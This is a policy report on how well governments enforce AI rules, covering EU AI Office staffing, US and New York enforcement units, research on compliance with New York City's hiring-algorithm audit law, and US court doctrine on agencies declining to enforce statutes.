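Each member state needs a market surveillance authority, which also serves as the country's single point of contact, and a notifying authority, which designates the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. In March 2026, Marcelin reported that eight countries had a contact on the Commission's list. Gao (2026) still gave that count in August in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that described the member states as lagging behind the AI Office.

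The list is only a rough measure of readiness. Eight may be too low, because a government may have chosen its authority without getting it onto the list. A listed authority may also have as few as two officials, who share their time with other work such as toy safety inspections. Readiness also varies considerably between countries. AI Founders described Czechia as one of the most advanced countries in Central and Eastern Europe in carrying out the Act.

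Lack of money is part of the difficulty. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, said in May 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" (Riley, 2025, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*). He pointed out that countries already struggled to pay for their data protection agencies, and doubted that governments in a budget crisis would put AI regulation ahead of public services. Christoph makes a similar comparison with the EU's data protection law, where critics have accused some national authorities of having too few resources and applying the rules inconsistently.

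Zenner also suggested that richer countries might not want to pay for enforcement. Governments are investing heavily in AI companies, he said, "and you don't want to enforce against that." In those countries, a shortage of inspectors would partly reflect the government's priorities.

Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build up their capacity, which would be about mid-2027 to mid-2028 at the earliest, counting from when he spoke. The postponed duties for many high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, so a country that began hiring in 2025 might be ready in time. A country that had not named a contact by March 2026 would have to build its capacity faster than he thought likely to meet that date.

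### Federal agencies in the United States

Total staff numbers are a poor measure of the main American federal agencies' capacity to enforce AI rules, because their staff also do other work. The Federal Trade Commission's lawyers handle competition cases and many kinds of consumer fraud, of which false claims about AI products are only one. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has to watch many other goods besides AI chips. For either agency, the useful figure would be the number of people who spend their time on AI cases.

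The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for the federal government, is more specialised, but it doesn't impose fines. A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for it, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Even if Congress passed the bill, it would still have to appropriate the money in separate legislation, and it often appropriates less than it has authorised.

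Authorised posts can go unfilled, as they have at the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which works on making the department's own AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that only three were filled in February 2026. The department had 378 recorded uses of AI at the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is 126 uses per filled post, compared with about 38 if all ten had been filled.

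The labour market was probably not the main cause of the vacancies. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill them during a reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The department's main forum for coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials put down to other priorities. During that time, staff from four parts of the department had problems they thought the forum could have helped with. In January 2026 the department adopted a new strategy that put speed first. The auditors recommended that the department deal with the staffing problem, and it agreed.

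### New York and California

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI unit on November 17, 2026, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will lead enforcement of the Act. StateScoop reports that its other jobs include helping with the state's laws on chatbots and suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. The unit will also write policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office.

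EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James named Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office, to run the unit and was still hiring the rest of the team when she announced it. If the unit ends up with ten people, perhaps three or four will have time for frontier developers. The others will handle scams and chatbots, which produce more complaints and more visible victims.

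The unit can get help from elsewhere in the office, however. It belongs to the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Experienced litigators from the rest of the division could join a large case, but they would have to leave other work to do so. In the newsletter that reported the launch, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, James (2026) also announced a lawsuit over the exploitation of immigrant workers at a former hotel and the arrest of a real estate broker accused of fraud.

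The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, will administer the RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10 and will receive their incident reports. Those developers pay its costs, so its budget should be less vulnerable than ASSET's to a bad year for the state's finances. If a developer reports an incident late, DIGIT will have the dates, but ASSET will have to bring the lawsuit. If DIGIT is well staffed but ASSET is not, New York could end up with good records and few cases.

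California divides the work in a similar way between its Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General's Department of Justice. A small team can read the reports of a few developers, particularly if serious incidents are rare, but judging whether a report leaves out something important takes the same expertise as an investigation. The AI expert the Attorney General plans to hire would help an office that had none, but one person could hardly follow several developers at once.

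In a November 2026 survey of state chief information officers, at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI initiatives, but 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge, according to StateScoop. Chief information officers mostly manage state governments' own use of AI, so the survey does not measure what attorneys general can do. But it suggests that state prosecutors who seek technical help elsewhere in the government will often find nobody free to give it.

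### The figures side by side

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-staffed government body working on advanced AI in Europe, but it has no AI law to enforce. It tests models and studies their risks, and had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It began in 2023 with £100 million. Transformer compared this with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, but the two sums may cover different lengths of time.

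| Body | Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | more than 140 | all staff | 2026 | Agence Europe |
| EU AI Office | about 165 | all staff, with 40 new contract posts included | August 2026 | Nair |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | more than 40 | staff | 2026 | Agence Europe |
| EU AI Office, unit evaluating advanced models | 36 | staff | July 2026 | Stan |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | funding | 2025 | Transformer |
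| EU member states | 8 of 27 | countries with a contact point on the Commission's list | March 2026 | Marcelin |
| UK AI Security Institute | about 250 | all staff, about 90 of them technical | August 2025 | Transformer |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million | initial funding | 2023 | Transformer |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $100 million a year | sum that a draft bill would authorise | 2026 | StateScoop |
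| Pentagon Responsible AI Division | 3 of 10 | authorised posts with someone in them | February 2026 | Oliverio |
| New York ASSET unit | head named, hiring under way | state of recruitment | November 2026 | EconoTimes |

### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff. In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the EU salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to offer specialists more.

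Expanding the office would not be very expensive at the salaries it already offers. Growing from 36 people to 160 would mean hiring 124 more, at a cost of about $15 million a year before overheads if each earned $120,000. By comparison, Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. If the office matched industry pay at $1 million each, the same 124 people would cost more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer gave as the office's funding.

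Few governments could pay that much, but the evidence suggests they don't always have to. The AI Office has recruited a researcher from Oxford, someone from Google and someone from the British institute. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Some specialists evidently accept a large pay cut for work they think is important, as long as the employer can hire them before they find another job.

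The Commission is slow to hire. It advertised for technology specialists in March 2024 and was still recruiting them in December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The senior posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the safety unit were still empty in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser post had closed in December 2024.

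Slow hiring keeps posts empty even in an office with enough money. For example, a unit with 40 posts that loses ten people a year and takes nine months to replace each one would have 7.5 vacancies on average, almost a fifth of its posts. If hiring took three months, it would have only 2.5 vacancies, giving the unit five more people without any increase in its authorised staff.

Nationality rules shrink the pool of candidates. AI Office staff must be EU citizens, and the office is also under pressure to balance nationalities across all 27 member states. Baneth thought this balance was an unwritten political wish rather than a formal requirement. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface said that very few AI specialists had European nationality to begin with, and that many of them moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The British institute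 can employ people of nearly any nationality in many of its technical jobs.

The institute's founders also deliberately kept it free of much of the usual civil service procedure, and it could pay more than normal government rates. But copying the British hiring rules might not bring the AI Office equally good candidates, because someone who wants to study how models behave may prefer a research institute to an office where they would use the same skills on compliance files. At least two AI Office staff moved to the institute in 2025. That is a noticeable loss for a unit of about 40 people, especially if they were among the few who could run a difficult evaluation.

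The new contracts may add to the turnover. They last one year at first and six years at most, which lets the Commission hire for a sudden increase in work without creating permanent posts. But specialists have to move to Brussels with only a year guaranteed, and those who stay must leave after six years. By then they will know the companies and their models better than almost anyone else in government, and the companies would be glad to hire them.

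### What headcount leaves out

The number of people an authority needs depends on whom it supervises. Twenty inspectors would be a fairly strong team for five frontier developers, with four people following each company all year. If the same team supervised 10,000 employers that use hiring software, and each inspector completed 40 checks a year, an employer could expect a visit about once every twelve years. National market surveillance authorities and city agencies face this second kind of problem, so their shortages may matter more than the AI Office's, though they attract less attention.

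An authority can also save effort by scrutinizing some companies less than others. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised more trust to developers that sign its code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the AI Act's duties, and has told the others to expect more requests for information. This lets a small unit concentrate on fewer companies. The danger is that the unit could accept a signature instead of checking, which would benefit a developer that is good at paperwork but careless about testing.

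Legal powers can matter more than staff numbers. The British institute has several times as many people as the AI Office's evaluation unit, but no AI statute lets it fine a developer for refusing access to a model. The Commission can impose such fines and demand source code. It can also appoint independent experts from the AI Act's scientific panel to carry out an evaluation, so its own staff don't need every skill. Christoph cautions that few outside experts are qualified to assess frontier models, so the Commission will be looking for evaluators in the same small pool it hires from.

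An investigation needs legal and procedural skills as well as technical staff. Nair expects an office with many technology specialists to focus on the models, and one with many lawyers and paralegals to focus on documents and procedure. A case built on a good evaluation can still fail in court if the office mishandled the company's right to reply. The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases when it took on companies such as X. Those colleagues can teach the AI Office how to run a case against a rich and uncooperative company, but they probably can't explain how a model was trained.

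Computing power is easy to overlook in a budget. To test whether a model can carry out a long task, such as breaking into a network, evaluators may have to run it hundreds of times, and each run can be expensive. An authority can ask the developer to provide the computing power, but the developer then knows what the evaluators are testing and can influence how much testing they do. Language models could help a small team search a million internal documents, but an office investigating a developer might not want to use that developer's own model on the evidence.

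Information from outside can save an agency a good deal of searching. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a complaint form for the public and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. An engineer who knows which test a company left out may save an evaluation team months of work. But staff also have to read the complaints that come in, and most will probably be of little use to a unit that mainly supervises model makers.

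Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. More staff might not have helped the Commission learn of it sooner, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

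## How violations stay hidden: New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has even less information than the Commission. It enforces Local Law 144, the city's rule on hiring software, which is probably the AI rule that outsiders have studied most closely. Two teams of researchers have searched employers' websites for the disclosures the law requires, and state auditors have examined the department's work. They found that violations can go unnoticed for years even though the disclosures are supposed to be on public websites.

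### What an employer has to do

An independent auditor must audit each hiring or promotion tool for bias every year. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects, then divides that by the highest group's share to get the group's impact ratio. For example, if a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.8. If the tool scores candidates instead, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

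The employer must then post a summary of the results in a "clear and conspicuous" place on the jobs section of its website. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool. According to DLA Piper, the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different kind of assessment, but according to *Null Compliance*, the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

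Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio for hiring tools and only requires employers to measure and publish the ratio. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with the city law.

Applicants cannot sue under the law. Only the city can seek penalties, which the law sets at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *Null Compliance*.

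### Employers judge whether the law applies to them

The law applies only to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The department held two rounds of public comment while working out the rules, including what that phrase means, and postponed the start date twice. Under the final rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

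Suppose two banks rent the same scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and references 25%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, so it doesn't. Someone who applies to both cannot tell which one needs an audit. The second bank may not be certain that it is exempt either, since a recruiter who sees a low score before an interview is unlikely to record how much it influenced the conversation.

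An employer that decides its tool falls outside the definition doesn't have to tell anyone or give a reason, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. The department keeps no public collection of audits where someone might notice that an employer is missing. The software vendors, who usually hold the data an auditor needs, have no duties under the law.

### A search of 391 employers

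For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

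The trained students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Even the students found the search frustrating, clicking through 17 or more pages on average and often confusing bias audits with diversity reports or privacy notices. They didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and retailers or warehouses may behave differently.

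The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers had to post an audit. The 14 that posted one make up about 5% of the total. If 10% of the employers used a tool covered by the law, about 27 should have posted an audit, and roughly half did. If 60% used one, about 160 should have posted an audit, and the compliance rate falls to about 9%. The count of 14 is also slightly unreliable, because at least one employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not apply to its tool.

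The researchers called this problem null compliance. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure is a violation because they cannot tell whether the rule applies. The researchers listed seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, some innocent. The table adds the evidence an investigator would need in each case.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is it a violation? | What would settle it |
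|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No | A list of its hiring software |
| It uses a tool but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets the definition | How recruiters use the output |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition | Only if it is wrong | The weight recruiters give the output |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool | The date it began using the tool |
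| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes | The auditor's report or invoice |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned | A copy of the message |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous | The web address |

In every row but the last, the evidence is inside the company. The researchers learned little more by asking the companies. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which may well have been true.

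Some employers appear to have had audits done and kept them private. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail that test. The published audits therefore probably make the tools on the market look fairer than they are. The researchers could not prove this, since fairer tools or measurement errors could produce the same pattern.

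### What the published audits are worth

Readers may learn little about whether a tool is fair even when an employer has posted an audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 for their 2025 study, *Auditing the Audits*, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. A team of six spent hundreds of hours on the work, partly because some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The team found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage applications. Not all such software scores or ranks people, so the missing audits are another case of null compliance.

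Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. Each report in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios, so a few low ones could be spread over many reports.

Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several, these people outnumbered those whose details were known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and their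 ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. In the audits that gave the number of such applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. On the milder assumption that the missing applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little of its own data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats people. The law also allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data. An employer could follow the rules and still publish a misleading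 audit, and Gerchick and colleagues thought that only a small part of the problems they found came from breaking the law's rules.

### Two complaints in two years

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. To complain, a rejected applicant has to know that software assessed them, suspect that the employer gave its output enough weight for the law to apply, and notice that the audit or notice is missing. The notice is supposed to tell applicants about the software, so an employer that sends none also hides the violation from them. An applicant who finds out anyway gains little by complaining, because a penalty would not bring them compensation or the job.

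In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In fiscal 2025 alone, the City of New York reported 2,954 complaints referred for inspection across all the department's work.

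The auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and only three of their 12 calls reached the department. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit more fully in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts bias audits under the law and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement. They report that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The online complaint instructions were unclear, and the department had never investigated why it received so few complaints.

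Misrouted calls explain only a small part of the low number of complaints. If a quarter of callers got through and both complaints came by phone, about eight people tried to complain in two years. Twelve test calls are too few for a precise estimate, but even several times eight callers would be very few in a city with millions of workers. Most people who could have complained but didn't probably never knew they had grounds to.

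The department reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public postings. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were real violations, and employers might be able to explain some of them. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the department's review was superficial. DLA Piper reports that the department used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation in its review.

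The choice of companies mattered at least as much as the quality of the review. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made lists of companies with published audits, and the department took its 32 names from those lists. All 32 had therefore made some attempt to comply. A company that had ignored the law completely could not have been on the lists, so we can infer almost nothing about how common violations are from the single violation the department found.

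### Whether the city could investigate without a complaint

The 2024 paper *Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints and states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively or demand documents. The state auditors, however, concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

Both can be right, because the department's investigative powers do not have to come from Local Law 144. The department has general authority to investigate and sue, and its commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm describes these powers mainly in connection with consumer protection, so an employer might go to court to challenge a subpoena about its hiring software.

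The department's conduct supports the auditors. It reviewed 32 companies without a complaint about each, and when the auditors criticised it for relying on complaints, it said its resources were limited. If it had believed the law forbade it to do more, it would presumably have said so. The best reading is that the department could have questioned employers on its own initiative, but that the law gave it no routine information, such as annual filings, to help it decide whom to question.

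### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That is a weak defence, because it had barely looked for such evidence and the law makes it hard to find. Its argument that it lacked resources is stronger. Six months before the audit came out, then-Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department was not an expert in either AI or discrimination (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The law had passed in the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, which gave the department no new resources to fill that gap. She said the department put education first and had not received a significant number of complaints.

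The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, and staff training. It also agreed to consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and include interviews and tool demonstrations in its investigations.

Timko and Schmidt name three recommendations that the department would not fully adopt. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints. It also would not commit to investigating every potential violation the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some. The changes it accepted should help it handle the complaints it receives and read published audits more carefully. They do little about employers that have published nothing, and may even discourage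 publication, since an employer that posts an audit now faces closer scrutiny than one that doesn't.

The department gave that reply under its previous leadership. Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over as commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new division for research and data analysis. The firm expects algorithmic decision-making to be one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a speech in which Levine stressed enforcing existing laws.

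The department can approach a whole industry without waiting for complaints. In February 2026 it carried out inspections across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). That campaign dealt with predatory agencies rather than hiring software, and it was easier to organise than one on Local Law 144 would be, because the agencies were registered businesses that the city already knew about, while there is no register of employers that use hiring algorithms.

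City legislators have also acted, but mostly on other problems. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. In October the Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills that would add civil penalties, private rights of action and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that these overlapping forms of enforcement would expose companies to substantial litigation risk (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

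### Employers that changed without being caught

Some employers changed their behaviour even though the department was doing so little to enforce the law. *Null Compliance* describes one company that said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City because of the law. The paper also mentions other employers that claimed to have stopped using the tools there, and argues that the law's best chance of changing the industry was to make employers ask whether they needed such software at all.

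The published audits also suggest that companies had reasons to comply besides the expected penalty. When the 2025 study appeared, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. A company that cared only about the expected penalty would have had little reason to pay an auditor, yet dozens of audits exist. Company lawyers may have advised caution before anyone knew how the city would enforce the law, and some vendors had audits done to reassure their customers.

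This is evidence against the claim that rules achieve nothing without enforcement, but there isn't much of it. The reports of dropping the tools came from a few employers describing their own behaviour. Employers with good audit results seem to have been more likely to publish them. It also isn't known whether applicants were better off when a company gave up its software, because the recruiters who replaced it may have been more or less biased, and no law requires employers to audit them.

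Voluntary compliance may also have declined. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could find follow-up audits from 2024 for only 13 of them, although the law requires a new audit every year a tool is in use. Employers may have stopped complying because they saw others ignore the law without being punished, much as paper mills came to expect less enforcement when violations went unpunished. But some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have posted a new audit that the researchers didn't find.

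### Drafting, capacity and effort

Violations stayed hidden mainly because of how the law was drafted. Even if the department had reviewed every published audit perfectly, it would have checked only 14 of the 267 employers with New York jobs in the Cornell sample. The other 253 could publish nothing without revealing whether they had broken the law, because the law's definition of a covered tool depends on facts that only the employer knows. That definition was partly a political choice, since earlier research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying had helped shape it. The weak rules on test data and missing applicants were also drafting failures, and even a better-funded department would have had to accept many of the same misleading audits under them.

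The department was slow to become good at this work because judging an auditor's methods takes some statistical skill, and the city gave the job to an agency without that skill or the money to hire it. But limited capacity does not explain everything that went wrong in the review of the 32 companies. The workbook already existed, and the city's technology office had already advised the department on its rules. State auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies, so the task probably did not require rare expertise. The department's failure to use the available help looks more like a lack of effort, although an overstretched official might not have had time to ask for it.

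The department could have used its general powers to make up for some of the bad drafting. It could have written to 50 randomly chosen employers hiring in the city, asked whether they used software to score or rank applicants and how much weight they gave the results, and subpoenaed those whose answers looked doubtful. If 20 were using a covered tool without an audit, the city would have known that violations were common, while finding only one would have given some support to its belief that they were rare. Sending 50 letters would not have required a large budget, and the new commissioner could still do it without a change in the law.

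## When the US government chooses not to enforce

New York City's department did little to enforce Local Law 144, but it never announced that employers could ignore the law. The US federal government has sometimes told companies in advance that it will not apply a statute to them. Outsiders can rarely get a court to reverse that decision, because American judges generally let the executive branch decide whether to bring a case.

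### Why courts stay out of it

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the drugs the states planned to use for their lethal injections, because the agency had approved those drugs as medicines but not for executions. The FDA refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal.

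The justices' reasons were mostly practical. Before an agency acts, it has to judge whether anyone broke the law, whether it is likely to win, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and it knows more about these things than a court does. An agency that declines to act also uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, and its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge a suspect.

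Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it has to act. The Court's example was a law under which the Secretary of Labor had to investigate a union member's complaint about an election and sue if he found probable cause. The drug law, by contrast, only authorised investigations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also has wide discretion, since it brings a case only if it thinks doing so would serve the public interest.

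In a footnote, the Court left open whether judges could step in if an agency "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicated its duties. Justice William Brennan listed other situations he thought the ruling did not cover, such as when an agency refuses to enforce its own regulation or takes a bribe. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win, because it had given a good reason for working on other problems first. But he thought the presumption conflicted with the rule of law, and he preferred that courts review refusals to enforce and defer to agencies that were really rationing their resources.

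A later case, *United States v. Texas* (2023), made it harder to challenge non-enforcement in court. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told immigration officers to concentrate on people who threatened national security, public safety or border security. Texas and Louisiana sued, arguing that under the statute the department "shall" arrest certain other people too, and that the policy was costing them money. The Supreme Court held that the states lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because courts do not normally recognise anyone's interest in the prosecution of somebody else.

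In *United States v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that states lacked standing to challenge federal immigration-enforcement priorities, even though the statutes said the executive "shall" arrest certain noncitizens. The Court suggested that a challenge might fare better if Congress authorised a defined group of injured people to sue and allowed judges to order more enforcement, though it did not promise to accept such a law. It also said the analysis might differ if the executive had wholly abandoned its duties or had combined non-enforcement with benefits such as work permits. Welty (2023) pointed out in *United States v. Texas and Discretion in Arrest and Prosecution* that the Court never defined an "extreme case" of non-enforcement. The Congressional Research Service (2023) expected the ruling to affect states' challenges to federal enforcement policies well beyond immigration.

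Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents and let only the Commerce Department enforce the duty. If the department ignored every late report from one favoured company, a safety group would probably have no standing to sue. A rival that had spent money on reporting promptly would probably have none either, unless the statute gave it a right to sue.

However, the Court in *Texas* distinguished whether judges can review a policy from whether the policy is legal. It added that the executive has no general authority to disregard statutes. The law review article *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) describes how the Court's decisions leave unclear whether the power not to enforce is absolute or only unsuitable for judges to supervise. In the second case, an official who refuses to apply a law may be acting illegally even though no court will stop him, and a company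 that relies on the refusal is still breaking the law.

### Ranking cases and suspending a law

If an understaffed agency gives late paperwork its lowest priority, a company that files late will probably escape a fine, but it can't be sure. Suppose the company has a 2% chance of a $1 million fine and would save $10,000 by filing late. The expected penalty is $20,000, so filing on time is still cheaper. If the agency announces that it will not fine late filers, the expected penalty falls to zero, and every company finds out at once.

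Ranking violations by priority can be hard to tell apart from suspending the law, because an agency that publishes its priorities also tells companies which violations are relatively safe. It helps to ask whether more staff would lead to more cases, and whether officials could still act in a serious enough case. If the answer to both is no, the agency has in effect suspended the law.

### A year without the TikTok law

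The clearest recent example involves the ownership of a social media platform rather than AI. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. From January 19, 2025, the Act barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, had sold it. A company that violates the Act can be fined up to $5,000 for each American user it thereby helps to get, keep or update the app, so a store that served 50 million of them could owe $250 billion.

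On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law that would ban TikTok in the US unless its Chinese owner sold it. Three days later, on his first day in office, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, which he did not do. On April 4 he extended the pause to June 19, and later orders extended it to September, December and then January 23, 2026.

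Companies differed in how much they trusted these promises. The firms that hosted TikTok's service restored it within a day of the ban, relying on an assurance Trump gave before he took office. Apple and Google, which had removed the app from their stores, did not restore it until February 13. By then they had letters from the Attorney General, according to the news reports quoted in MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act*. For more than three weeks, a signed executive order alone did not convince the two companies that they were safe.

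Attorney General Pam Bondi went further in April. In the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), a set of letters dated April 5, she told Apple and Google that they had committed no violation and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. Her letters that day to Amazon, Microsoft and several other companies also said they had committed no violation, but did not give up any claims. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, lists ten companies that received letters over the whole period and reports that many of the letters did give up claims.

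Techdirt's *Don't Worry About That Pesky Law Congress Passed, And SCOTUS Upheld* suggests that the companies would want a waiver because a new president's Attorney General could prosecute them for their current conduct. The usual federal time limit for civil penalties is five years, so a claim from January 2025 would last until January 2030, a year into the next president's term. With $250 billion at stake, avoiding even a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay would be worth $250 million.

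No court has decided whether the waiver is valid. Bondi based it on her authority over federal litigation, including the power to settle cases. But parties to a settlement normally each give something up, and she did not ask Apple or Google for anything in the letters. She also read the Act as leaving intact the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. Lawfare called the letters' central claims astonishing in their implications for executive power. Even if a court rejected the waiver, it might be reluctant to punish companies for believing the Attorney General.

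Nobody else could sue under the Act, because only the Attorney General can enforce it. Bondi told the companies that the department would intervene in lawsuits if necessary to protect that exclusive authority.

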